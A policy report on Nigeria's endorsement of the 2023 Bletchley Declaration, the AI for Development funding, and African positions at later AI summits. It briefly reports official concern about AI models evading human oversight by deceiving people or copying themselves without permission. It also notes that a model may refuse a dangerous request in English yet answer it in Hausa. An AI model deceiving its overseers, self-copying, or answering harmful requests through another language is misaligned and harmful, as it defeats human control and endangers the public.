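# Nigeria and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety

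## What the Bletchley summit was and what its Declaration says

The Bletchley Declaration is a statement on the opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to it on 1 November 2023, the first day of the two-day AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park. Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda were the only African countries among them. The Declaration deals mainly with frontier AI, roughly the most capable models of the day. It is a political text and is not legally binding, so what a state took on by endorsing it depends almost entirely on the wording.

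### Why Britain called the summit, and how it ran

Britain called for a summit because AI was advancing quickly. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a briefing written before the event, argued that far more powerful models might soon appear, that developers sometimes could not predict what their models would do, and that by default the models could reach people who meant harm. It proposed that the summit focus on misuse, such as using a model to help with a biological or cyber attack, and on loss of control over advanced systems whose behaviour departs from human values and intentions. It left misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation to national governments and existing international work, such as that of the Council of Europe, a choice that led to much of the later criticism.

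O'Keeffe (2023), in the legal commentary *The Bletchley Declaration*, thought the event also showed a British desire to lead in the field.

The briefing put expected attendance at about 100, drawn from a small number of countries, companies and other bodies that had already given the subject some thought. About 150 people came, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The 31 October attendance list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) includes 27 governments besides the host, 46 universities and civil society groups, some 40 companies and industry bodies, and seven international organisations. Even so, civil society groups complained that the organisers had shut them out, according to Meyer's Fortune article *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer, but it's a solid start* (2023).

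The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the programme for the event, lists eight roundtables planned for the first day. Four were about risks: misuse, sudden leaps in capability, loss of control, and the effects of frontier AI on society, including global inequality. The other four were about what AI developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do. According to the summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the misuse group thought that the best models of the time made attacks "slightly easier" for unskilled people. The group on loss of control agreed that existing models posed no existential risk, but found too little evidence to rule one out for future models and mentioned a possible pause in some frontier development. None of the eight roundtable chairs came from an African government or institution.

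On the second day, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, led a session for a small group of governments, companies and experts, while Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, convened the other ministers. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) lists three ministerial roundtables, all chaired by British ministers, on priorities up to 2028, next steps for cooperation, and the benefits of AI. China's vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, had joined on the first day, but China was absent on the second, according to the news report *At UK's AI Summit developers and govts agree on testing*. Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, had already suggested that some sessions of "like-minded countries" might not be appropriate for China.

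### What endorsing states affirm, resolve and merely note

The full text is in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Its verbs indicate how firmly the governments commit to each point. "Resolve" comes closest to a promise, "affirm" signals agreement on a principle, and "welcome", "note" and "recognise" oblige them to very little.

The Declaration's opening paragraphs concern AI in general. The governments affirm that AI should be designed, developed, deployed and used safely, and in a way that is human-centric, trustworthy and responsible. They list issues raised by AI systems already used in housing, employment, health and justice, including privacy, bias, transparency and human oversight. They affirm that addressing these issues is necessary and urgent, but don't say who should do it or by when. They only "note" a potential for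 unforeseen risks from deceptive content.

The Declaration defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the capabilities of "today's most advanced models". It also includes some narrow AI systems, built for one task or a few, if they could do comparable harm. The pre-summit briefing had used the term only for general-purpose models and treated narrow systems as something to consider alongside them. The Declaration sets no fixed threshold, such as an amount of computing power, so the definition changes with the state of the art, and a model that met it in November 2023 may well no longer do so.

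The endorsing governments attribute the risks of these models to intentional misuse and unintended problems of control. They are "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier AI making disinformation worse. In the Declaration's strongest sentence, they accept a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not, but they take no position on how likely catastrophe is. The only thing they describe as especially urgent here is gaining a better understanding of the risks and possible responses.

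The Declaration's paragraph on international cooperation contains its first real resolutions and most of its escape clauses. Governments resolve to work together on the broad range of AI risks through existing international forums. On frontier AI, they resolve to intensify their cooperation, to include more countries, and to identify, understand and "as appropriate act" on the risks. Each government decides what is appropriate. They also recognise that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, which could include classifying risks according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". IoT World Today's *5 Takeaways From UK AI Safety Summit* makes the same point. Under this wording, one state could treat a system as high-risk and another could leave it alone without either departing from the Declaration. The wording on common principles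 and codes of conduct is weaker still, since governments only note that cooperation on them is relevant "where appropriate".

The passage on developing countries matters most for Nigeria, and its wording is among the weakest in the Declaration. Governments note the importance of inclusive AI and of bridging the digital divide. They reaffirm that international collaboration "should endeavour" to involve a broad range of partners, "as appropriate", and they welcome policies that "could help" developing countries build AI capacity and use AI for sustainable growth. No government commits to providing funding, computing power or training. Britain and its partners separately announced the £80 million AI for Development collaboration at Bletchley, but the Declaration does not mention it. A Nigerian official could quote the passage to support a request for help, but not to claim that any government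 is obliged to provide it.

In the Declaration, governments affirm that those who develop frontier AI, especially unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems, have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through safety testing, evaluations and other suitable measures. They "encourage" all relevant actors to provide "context-appropriate" transparency about their plans to measure, monitor and reduce dangerous capabilities. *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) interprets the responsibility as falling on well-resourced technology companies and the governments of the countries that house them. On that reading, a government with no such company in its country has little to do under this part of the Declaration.

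The Declaration then sets out a two-part agenda for frontier AI. The first part is scientific. Governments will identify risks of shared concern and build a common, evidence-based understanding of them, which they will maintain as capabilities grow. The second part is "building respective risk-based policies across our countries", which includes more transparency from private developers, suitable evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing, and the development of public sector capability and scientific research. This second part comes closest to giving national governments specific tasks, but it is also the most heavily qualified. Countries collaborate "as appropriate" and recognise that their approaches may differ with national circumstances and legal frameworks. The Declaration sets no deadline, reporting procedure or minimum standard for these policies. A state with no risk-based AI policy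 would therefore be hard to call in breach, though it would also have trouble showing that it had followed the agenda.

The Declaration's last two resolutions are to support an "internationally inclusive network" of research on frontier AI safety, and to sustain an inclusive global dialogue and continue such research. The network includes existing collaborations as well as new ones, so governments did not have to set up anything new. They also look forward to meeting again in 2024. In describing the Declaration, the British Chair's Summary uses the word "committed" only for further collaboration on a shared scientific understanding of the risks. At the summit, the same governments also agreed to support a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report.

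### Legal status and the count of countries

O'Keeffe called the Declaration a non-binding commitment without "legislative teeth". The text supports this description, as it has no clause on ratification, entry into force, monitoring or breach.

Most people say that countries "signed" the Declaration, which is imprecise. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, said that every nation at the summit had signed, and Scully (2023), in *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, told the British parliament that 28 governments had signed. But the official text has no signature block and ends with a list under the words "The countries represented were". The UK government's press release of the day, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), refers to "countries endorsing the Declaration" and lists Nigeria among them. Endorsing a text like this means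 agreeing to it publicly, which creates a political expectation but no treaty obligation.

The list's 29 entries are 28 countries and the European Union, which appears alphabetically between China and France. According to a note at the end, "countries" can include international organisations, which made miscounts almost inevitable. O'Keeffe gave 27 countries, including the EU. RNZ's *A.I safety commitment signed by 29 countries, NZ not present at summit* (2023) gives 29 countries plus the EU. Some Nigerian reports count the EU among the 28. The British press release may be the source of that error, because its first bullet point refers to 28 countries "including the US, EU and China", though the correct figure appears two paragraphs later. The Australian minister, Husic, also gives the correct figure in *Australia signs the Bletchley Declaration at AI Safety Summit*, counting Australia, 27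 other countries and the EU.

The attendance list is also an unreliable guide to which countries agreed the Declaration. Chile is named in the Declaration but is not on the list. New Zealand is on the list, but RNZ reported that the country had no representative at the summit and therefore did not sign. IT Professionals NZ's *Responsible AI toolkits launched as nations release the Bletchley Declaration on AI* called the reason unclear and raised the possibility that the change of government then under way in Wellington was a factor. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024. In *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety*, Collins, the minister responsible, presented this as a complement to a ministerial statement the country had signed that May at the next summit, in Seoul. British officials recorded the accession in a line beneath the original list, so the number of countries that agreed the text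 at Bletchley is still 28.

### The safety testing statement of 2 November

On the second day, a smaller group went further than the Declaration by backing the text in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The ten countries in the group were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They were joined by the European Union and ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. No African state was in the group, and neither were China, India or Brazil, which had all endorsed the Declaration the day before.

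The Declaration says that developers should test their models, and the statement added a role for governments in testing. Governments recognised their "increasing role" in seeing that outsiders evaluate frontier models, before and after release, for dangers to national security, public safety and society. They planned to invest in public testing capability, work towards shared standards and, where that was safe, share results with other countries where a model would be used. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, a government body to test advanced models and research their risks, as its contribution. The UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023) describes the change as a move away from leaving the question of safety to the companies alone.

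The statement is also carefully worded. Governments "plan" to do these things, "depending on their circumstances". The Chair's Summary goes somewhat further and describes them as agreeing to "state-led testing" before release. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said in the press release that voluntary commitments would not be meaningful without more accountability.

Under the statement, governments are to ensure that models "developed within their countries" are evaluated, which leaves testing mostly to the few states that host the developers. A country like Nigeria, where people use the models but do not develop them, is still responsible for protecting its citizens and may receive test results. The last sentence adds that the participants will, "as appropriate", look to support safety testing capabilities "with developing country partners", but it names no partner, sum or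 date.

### How contemporaries judged the Declaration

Most of the praise was for the countries agreeing at all. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran an AI research programme at Cambridge, called the Declaration an important step and was heartened by a consensus that ranged from Kenya to the United States and China. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* (2023), Robert Trager thought the agreement on security risks was probably the summit's most important achievement. Ciaran Martin argued that the alternative to Bletchley was no event at all. Meyer was less impressed and saw few firm commitments and mostly a "pretty good snapshot" of what governments then understood about AI.

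Critics objected for different reasons. Keegan McBride, also at Oxford, expected the summit to have little impact and thought that the G7's work on AI and a new American executive order had weakened it. Carissa Véliz argued that the summit would have failed if it produced only "a toothless and vague declaration" and some nice photos. John Tasioulas complained that the Declaration used "safety" to cover nearly every value, and judged it perhaps "largely symbolic". Brent Mittelstadt made nearly the opposite objection, that by concentrating on frontier AI and defining safety narrowly, the summit had ignored a decade of research on the harms of systems already in use.

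Tasioulas and Mittelstadt can both be right, because they are describing different parts of the Declaration. The broad values appear in the opening paragraphs, where governments mostly affirm principles and welcome existing efforts, while the agenda and the research network cover only frontier AI. A government mainly worried about bias, jobs or access to technology would find all three mentioned in the Declaration, but hardly any work planned on them.

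Several of the summit's admirers also thought the hard part was still to come. Trager pointed out that the summit had produced no agreed path to international standards or oversight, and Ó hÉigeartaigh saw cooperation on concrete governance as the test. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), an academic study of British AI regulation, treats it as undisputed that Bletchley began a repeated process of consensus-building. But China declined to sign the declaration at the next summit, held in Seoul six months after Bletchley.

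## Nigeria at Bletchley: who went, what they said and what was announced

Britain's attendance list for the summit has two Nigerian entries, the government and Rise Networks, a private Lagos organisation that works on data and AI for development. The list includes only institutions, but Nairametrics' *Nigeria, 27 other countries sign 'Bletchley Declaration' on AI safety* identifies the government's representative as Bosun Tijani, who headed the Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy. Rise Networks, which the UK government listed under "Industry and related organisations", was represented by its founder, Toyosi Akerele-Ogunsiji.

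Tijani is the only Nigerian official mentioned in the published accounts of the event. They don't mention anyone from the National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA), the government body that develops and regulates information technology. Other officials may well have travelled with him without anyone recording it.

About three weeks earlier, Kumar Iyer, a director-general at Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office (FCDO), had told an innovation conference in Lagos that Britain planned to work with the Nigerian government on AI safety and the security risks of AI models, according to *UK to partner with Nigeria on AI safety, security risks* (Akintaro, 2023). The support Britain announced for Nigeria at Bletchley was for research skills and datasets.

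### What Tijani said

Tijani gave a speech at the summit, but it is unclear at which session, and no full text appears to be public. The available record consists of a statement in a British press release, a longer version that the ministry issued the next day, and a few sentences in the Nigerian press.

The British statement appears in *UK unites with global partners to accelerate development using AI* (2023), the UK government's announcement of the AI for Development collaboration. In it, Tijani called AI an unprecedented opportunity to "appropriate knowledge more quickly and seamlessly" in tackling social and economic problems. By "appropriate" he presumably meant acquire and use. He said policymakers had a duty to ensure that Nigeria could take part in creating value from AI, and that it was essential to work with "long-standing allies" to deepen the country's capacity and knowledge.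 The ministry's version, in TheCable's *ICYMI*, adds that the British programme fitted the ministry's strategic blueprint and would support its new research grants.

The only reported passage that mentions safety comes from Tijani's speech. Condia's *Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda to ensure AI safety with 'The Bletchley Declaration'* reports that he said AI offered a historic chance to "create ubiquitous access to insights and intelligence for global development", then cautioned about the need for "safe ethical and inclusive development". Ripples Nigeria's *Nigeria, 28 other nations sign 'Bletchley Declaration' on safe use of AI* reports that he told the summit Nigeria must explore AI and use it for the good of humanity. Condia quotes the same sentence beside its account of the research grants Nigeria had launched in October, so he may have used it more than once.

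Arise News' *28 Countries Agree To Safe and Responsible Development of Frontier AI* and Daily Trust's *Bletchley Declaration* both drew on a statement from the British Deputy High Commission in Nigeria, and both included Tijani's words about knowledge and value creation in their coverage of the Declaration. This was slightly misleading for Nigerian readers, because his words appeared to be Nigeria's comment on an AI safety agreement. Britain's main press release on the Declaration does not quote him, and the government in London had published his words as a comment on development funding.

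In his published remarks, Tijani did not mention any of the specific risks in the Declaration, such as misuse, loss of control, bias and privacy. His call for safe, ethical and inclusive development is close to the general principles in the Declaration's opening paragraphs, and "inclusive" also echoes its passage on developing countries. The ministry referred once in its statement to the "potential risks of using AI", which it said governance frameworks funded by the collaboration would help to manage.

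None of this shows what Tijani thought about catastrophic risk. Only a few sentences of the speech are public, and most of his other remarks come from a funding announcement, where a minister would have little reason to discuss biological weapons. His government did endorse the whole Declaration, including the sentence on catastrophic harm.

### The Rise Networks account

The fullest account by a Nigerian participant is Akerele-Ogunsiji's *Of Guardrails, Sandboxes & Human Centred Artificial Intelligence*, a set of notes dated November 2023. The notes combine summaries of the roundtable discussions with praise for various ministers, posts from the social network X, and advice for Nigeria. Only two passages report what she argued in the roundtables. The views are those of a participant from a private organisation.

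One of those passages is about the roundtable on frontier AI and society, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford. Akerele-Ogunsiji argued for technology that puts the well-being of society first. She believed that countries with less data and weaker technical and human capability face a greater risk if frontier AI ends up in the wrong hands. This addresses the Declaration's concern about misuse more directly than anything in Tijani's published remarks, and it gives a reason why misuse might hurt Nigeria more than Britain. She doesn't explain how, but one plausible explanation is that such countries have fewer specialists who could notice and contain an attack.

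She made a different point at the roundtable on what national policymakers should do, chaired by Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI. She said that a technology is "precarious to human society" if its makers exclude most of the people it is supposed to benefit. She wanted safe spaces where citizens of every class could examine and question new technologies. She was asking for a say in how AI develops, while Tijani's language of value creation concerns a share in what AI produces, and a country could get either without the other.

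Her case for open-source models, which outsiders can download, inspect and adapt, rests mostly on other people's statements. In an exchange on X, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, agreed with her that open platforms were "particularly crucial for developing countries". She also quotes Deborah Raji, a fellow of the Mozilla Foundation, who argued that open models are compatible with guardrails, that bigger models are not necessarily more dangerous, and that openness was then the only route to public accountability. She cites a Mozilla statement warning that hasty regulation could concentrate power and stifle innovation. Open models are attractive for Nigeria because a Lagos start-up can adapt one to local needs without paying to train its own from scratch.

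The argument is in tension with her worry about AI falling into the wrong hands, though. Anyone can download an open model, including people who mean harm, and its developer cannot take it back. The closest answer in the notes is Raji's proposal that unsafe use and inappropriate model development should have consequences. That helps only where a government can find the people responsible and act against them, and Akerele-Ogunsiji herself pointed out that some countries have less capability.

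She makes broad recommendations for Nigeria and for Africa more widely. She wants data centres, cloud services and fast internet connections, AI that adapts lessons to individual pupils, and public education about AI so that people can question its decisions. On safety, she proposes governance protocols that fit both local values and international human rights standards, ethics teaching within science and engineering courses, and ways to monitor how developers build models and hold them responsible for the results. She also urges Nigeria to keep attending international forums so that Africans help to shape the rules. She gives no costs or dates, doesn't say which Nigerian agency should do what, and doesn't propose that Nigeria test frontier models itself.

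Akerele-Ogunsiji also writes that Tijani spoke about the infrastructure and policy frameworks African countries would need for AI to grow. Her references include a LinkedIn post by Tijani about his engagements that week, so some of the wording in her summary may come from the post rather than the speech.

### AI for Development and the claim that Nigeria "joined" it

AI for Development was the main practical offer to African countries at Bletchley. Britain put the total at £80 million (about $100 million) over five years and promised £38 million of it. It also named Canada, the United States, the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation and unspecified "partners in Africa" as funders. Google and Microsoft provided supportive quotations but gave no figures.

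The British part of the plan came with targets:

- create or expand at least eight responsible AI research labs at African universities
- help at least ten countries create sound regulatory frameworks for AI
- make five or more African countries influential in the worldwide debate about AI
- bring the benefits of AI to the 700 million people who speak 46 African languages
- lower the barriers facing African AI innovators, together with the private sector.

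Some of these are much easier to check than others. Anyone can count labs, but it would be hard to show that a country had become influential or that a language community had benefited from AI.

According to the release, Nigeria was to get investment in postgraduate AI research skills and in "inclusive and locally focused datasets", and Kenya was to get support for innovation and for scaling it up. Britain did not say how much money either country would get. The planned investment in Nigeria made sense, because a model trained on little Hausa or Yoruba will usually perform poorly in those languages, and fixing that requires people with advanced training. The investment had little to do with the frontier risks that occupied most of the summit, although the wider collaboration did include work on AI governance.

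The ministry announced on 2 November that Nigeria had "joined" the $100 million partnership, although Nigeria doesn't seem to have been one of the partners. *Combining forces for a new phase of AI for development*, the announcement by Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), describes a funders' group made up of IDRC, the FCDO, the Gates Foundation and the American aid agency USAID. No African government was in it. Tijani was more exact when, according to Ripples Nigeria, he thanked Britain for "inviting us to be part of" its programme.

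Britain and Canada run the central programme together. FCDO's *AI for Development* (2025), the programme's first annual review, describes an executive committee of one senior official from the FCDO and one from IDRC, the two bodies that provide the whole £63.6 million budget. So Nigeria joined as a country where the programme would work, and its government neither pays for the programme nor sits on the committee that approves its plans and budgets. Nigerian researchers can still influence their own projects, and the programme presents local leadership as one of its principles.

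### What had reached Nigeria by 2026

Canada was funding Nigerian AI research before Bletchley. In 2020, Canada's IDRC and Sweden's aid agency launched AI for Development in Africa, a five-year, CAD20 million programme. One of its grants, worth CAD1.25 million, went to the University of Lagos for a research network on AI in education, according to the university's *UNILAG Wins Grant to Lead Artificial Intelligence Research in Africa*. A university in Benin and Data Science Nigeria were partners in the project. TechCabal (2025) also reports an IDRC grant to Yinka-Banjo, the computer scientist who founded the university's AI and robotics lab in 2018. Neither grant can simply be treated as a result of the summit.

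The British funding began with the programme's second phase, which runs from April 2024 to March 2029. By the April 2025 review, Britain's commitment had grown to £53 million and the programme was preparing to expand into Asia. By then, the FCDO had paid out £6.46 million, about 12% of its share, and called the year mainly one of "programme building". It gave no total for Nigeria.

The clearest Nigerian result of the second phase is a lab, but the FCDO's account of its status in 2025 is inconsistent. In its summary, the FCDO says the programme had "established" 12 labs in 11 countries, including Nigeria, but a later passage describes the Nigerian and Ethiopian labs as "soon to be established". The count of 12 exceeds the target of eight, but it included at least two labs that did not yet exist.

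Oladipupo Sennaike leads the Nigerian lab, which is at the University of Lagos. *Artificial Intelligence for Sustainable Development Goals (AI4SDG) Lab*, AI4D's own description of the project, sets out plans for foundational models in Hausa and Yoruba, personalised learning systems for marginalised communities, and ethical frameworks for AI in education. The work builds on the earlier education network and matches what Britain promised Nigeria in 2023 quite well, but the programme has published only aims for the lab so far, and no results.

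There are fewer results to report on the two specific promises. The programme supported 19 graduate and postgraduate students in its first year, nearly twice its target, but the FCDO did not say how many were Nigerian. Its grantees produced six datasets, including three from a lab in Ghana, on English accents, crop disease and solar panels on farmland, and two from a health network in Latin America. The FCDO did not identify any of the six as Nigerian. It said that most of the planned data work was on languages and was only then about to start, and it reported an £8 million investment with the Gates Foundation in a hub for African languages. Nigeria could gain a good deal from the hub, but the review does not give its share.

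The FCDO reported two other results involving Nigeria. Women smallholders had helped design an AI tool for growing and selling the Nsukka yellow pepper, a project that began in the programme's first phase, before the British funding. Grantees had also contributed to drafting Nigeria's national AI strategy. The FCDO doesn't say what they contributed, so it is hard to judge how much difference they made.

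Nigeria has gained more language data since Bletchley. *Two Years of Nigeria's National AI Strategy* (2026), from NITDA's centre for AI and robotics (NCAIR), puts the country's output at more than 6,000 hours of recorded speech. Britain had said it would support this kind of locally focused data, but it isn't clear whether AI for Development paid for any of it.

The Gates Foundation has provided larger sums earmarked for Nigeria. In 2025 it signed an agreement with the ministry for a Nigeria AI Scaling Hub, which is meant to spread AI tools that already work in health, agriculture and education. TechAfrica News (2025) reported that the foundation had committed up to $7.5 million over three years. The Gates Foundation's *Pan-Atlantic University Foundation* (2025) records a $4.6 million grant that November to a Lagos institution for a national platform in the same three fields. This grant is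 probably part of the earlier commitment. The foundation is one of the AI for Development funders, but these awards do not appear to belong to the British and Canadian programme. They also pay for scaling, which the 2023 announcement had assigned to Kenya.

The programme has since addressed AI safety more directly, though not in Nigeria. The UK government announced an African Hub for AI Safety, Security and Peace, also supported by AI for Development, at the University of Cape Town in South Africa, which had not endorsed the Declaration. British officials called the hub the programme's twelfth lab, but the FCDO had already counted 12 without it, which is another reason to treat the totals with care.

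Britain's commitment to the programme still runs to March 2029, but related funding has shrunk. USAID no longer takes part in the funders' group. Vota (2026), in *FCDO Promises to Halve the Digital Divide. Where Is the Money?*, reports a 56% cut in the FCDO's bilateral aid to Africa from its 2024/25 level. He found only one budget line for digital work in the FCDO's published spending plans, £70 million over three years, and could not establish whether it funded AI for Development. A 2026 UK parliamentary committee report, *The UK's development partnership with Nigeria*, includes AI among the partnership's priorities. The committee complained that the FCDO had still not published how much aid Nigeria would receive.

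## How African states framed AI risk and inclusion, from Bletchley to New Delhi

The public record contains even less from Kenya and Rwanda at Bletchley than from Tijani. In the UK government's announcement of AI for Development, Eliud Owalo, then Kenya's cabinet secretary for information, communications and the digital economy, talked about the opportunities that AI would open up through a broad coalition of partners. Like Tijani's statement in the same release, his comment concerned development funding, not the Declaration. Condia published a photograph of Rwanda's ICT minister, Paula Ingabire, with Tijani at the summit, but her remarks there seem to have gone unreported.

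The official summaries of the discussions say much more about inequality, but they attribute points to "participants" rather than countries, so they don't show what the African delegates contributed. In the Chair's Summary, the UK government recorded a concern that developing countries may have "limited access to the technology stack" (the chips, software, data and other layers needed to build AI) but will still feel the effects of its use. Participants also discussed biased training data, which can perpetuate harm. Many thought AI had to be accessible to be inclusive, and they mentioned the continental AI strategy the African Union was then preparing as one of several initiatives to build on.

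Some of the roundtables went further. According to the UK government's summaries, the group on AI and society thought known frontier models already posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". This use of "existential" is unusual, since the word usually refers to human extinction in debates about AI. The group on international cooperation made narrowing global inequality one of its three priorities for the following year, and the scientists wanted geographical and linguistic inclusion in research.

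China made the clearest public demand for a bigger role for developing countries. Its vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, called for them to have more "representation and voice" in AI governance and for open-source access to the technology, as reported in ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*.

Hall and Ray (2023), in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, credited the organisers with inviting governments from the Global South, including Nigeria's, but called the region's representation outside government "middling at best". They blamed practical obstacles as well as the choice of guests. Non-government participants had at most a month's notice, British visas took about three weeks on average, and travel was expensive.

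### Three arguments, and the reply about catastrophic risk

People who wanted more attention to Africa at these summits made three arguments that are easy to confuse. The first is that AI built elsewhere harms countries that cannot shape it. The second is that present harms deserve the same urgency as frontier risks. The third is that going without AI is itself a harm. These arguments call for different remedies, and a government could accept any one and reject the others.

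The argument about AI built elsewhere is that a developer in California can release a model that people in Lagos use the same day, though no Nigerian official has had any influence over its training data or safeguards. Akerele-Ogunsiji made a version of this argument at Bletchley, complaining that AI's makers exclude most of the people they claim to serve. The remedy is a say in the rules, but attending a summit may not provide much of one. Okolo (2026), in *Reframing Impact*, an interview about AI policy in poorer countries, describes policy meetings at which someone from a large AI company is always present, and says that Meta has helped shape and draft national AI strategies in African countries, including Nigeria. If she is right, foreign developers can influence Nigeria's AI rules as well as the models people use there.

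According to the Chair's Summary, participants at Bletchley wanted existing harms tackled with the same energy and urgency as frontier risks. After the New Delhi summit, Research ICT Africa, a South African policy institute, made the point more sharply in *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty* (2026), arguing that global safety discussions often ignore harms already common in the Global South, such as targeted hate, discrimination and damage to elections. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN call for written input* lists similar harms in Africa, including deepfakes, misinformation and gender-based violence that AI makes easier.

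Hall and Ray suggested that summits might neglect such problems because 27 governments can agree more easily on distant dangers than on election disinformation or copyright, where their interests already conflict. This is a plausible explanation for the agenda, but it isn't evidence about whether the distant dangers are real.

African officials have made the argument about access most often. A country without enough computing power, data or trained people misses improvements in health, farming and education that other countries get, and the gap may widen as those countries build on their lead. Tijani's remarks about creating value from AI are an example of this argument, as are the calls for AI partnerships from Ghanaian and Ugandan delegates reported in ITWeb Africa's *Global South wins hearts at India AI Impact Summit*.

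But access can also increase dependence. *The Seoul AI summit should put local capacity at the heart* (Chatham House, 2024) gives the example of Rwanda, which in 2020 announced a ten-year partnership with Babylon, a British digital health company, to deliver much of its primary care. Babylon's financial trouble in 2023 disrupted some of those services for many Rwandans. The commentary recommends "digital self-determination", which means giving people control over how technology and data are developed and used, rather than only consulting them, as donors have tended to do. It cites Lelapa AI, an African lab, and Ghana NLP, an open-source language project, as examples of work to support.

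The usual reply is that catastrophic risks cross borders too. If a model helps someone make a dangerous pathogen, an outbreak could reach Nigeria wherever it began, and a country with a weaker health system would probably suffer more. A dangerous open model would also be available everywhere.

Some African researchers make this case themselves. The programme in Research ICT Africa's *RIA at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) includes a roundtable that two African AI safety groups, AI Safety South Africa and ILINA, ran with the Tech Governance Project. It covered catastrophic risks and those from dual-use technology, which has both civilian and harmful applications. The programme described these risks as "underexplored in regional policy discussions". Kola Ijasan took part for Research ICT Africa, which criticises the focus on frontier risk, so the two camps are closer than their public positions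 suggest.

The reply is a convincing reason for African governments to care about frontier AI, but it is less helpful for deciding what they should do about it. Nigeria cannot inspect a model before an American company releases it. The practical options, such as better disease surveillance or a role in international testing, need the same skills and influence that the other arguments are about.

### Which African states endorsed each text

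Governments agreed a broad text at each of the four summits. Only Kenya and Rwanda, among African states, endorsed all four.

| Text | African states that endorsed it | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | Yes |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | Yes |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Djibouti, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa | Yes |
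| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Botswana, Egypt, Ethiopia, Gambia, Kenya, Mauritius, Morocco, Mozambique, Rwanda, Senegal, Seychelles, Tanzania | No |

### Seoul: more detail on both risk and inclusion

The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) names Nigeria among the 27 countries whose ministers endorsed it. The participants list in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) has 20 governments, and Rwanda is the only African one. Nigeria is missing from that list, as are Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands and New Zealand, which are also named in the statement. These countries may have joined remotely, attended only the ministers' session or endorsed the text without sending anyone. No Nigerian delegate's name or remarks seem to be on the public record, so only Nigeria's endorsement of the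 statement is certain.

The ministers' Seoul statement was much more specific about frontier risk than the Bletchley Declaration, which referred generally to the potential for catastrophic harm. The statement described two kinds of "severe" risk. A model might meaningfully help non-state actors make, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which such risks would become severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

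They also recognised a role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models in their own jurisdictions, including models that people there only deploy or use. This role applies to Nigeria. The passage on outside evaluation and the safety testing statement cover only models developed in the country concerned.

The statement has a separate section on inclusivity, with firmer wording than the Bletchley Declaration. Ministers recognised that countries should share the benefits of AI equitably, and were "committed to promoting AI education", including training that helps to bridge digital divides. They saw a need for more joint research and talent development with developing countries, and sought to encourage those countries to take part in discussions of AI governance. The statement contains no budget or deadline for these aims.

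In the paragraph on testing, which concerns both safety and inclusion, the ministers recognised that test methods need to consider cultural and linguistic diversity. This matters in practice for Nigeria because a model might refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Hausa, and a tester who works only in English would miss this.

### The safety-science group and Kenya's place in its network

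A day before the ministers met, leaders of the European Union and the same ten countries that had backed the safety testing statement at Bletchley agreed to the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The group again included no African state. The statement lists possible joint work, such as sharing information about models, monitoring safety incidents and creating common evaluations, and sets out an ambition to develop an international network. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had asked for such a network at Bletchley, but China was not in the group.

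Kenya was a member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes when it launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Kenya Daily Monitor's *Kenya Leads Africa's Participation in The International AI Safety Network Launch* (2024) lists the other members as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Germany and Italy, which had been in the Seoul group, were not separate members. The network was open to "government mandated offices" as well as safety institutes, which presumably made it easier for a country without a large testing body to join.

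Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, represented the country, and Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch* also describes Kenya as the only African member. Mwananchi's opinion article *Kenya must take lead in shaping the future of AI* claims that Kenya leads the network's efforts to test models for bias and make them more accurate in languages with little training data, such as Swahili. The article is promotional, so its claims warrant some caution. The work it describes would still be a sensible contribution, because it combines safety testing with a problem African users already have.

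The Standard's *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules* attributes Kenya's approach to a belief that smaller countries have more influence in multilateral forums than in bilateral deals with major powers. Kenya and Nigeria endorsed the same texts at Bletchley and Seoul, but only Kenya joined the technical network. Part of the reason may be that Kenya had a named envoy working on these forums.

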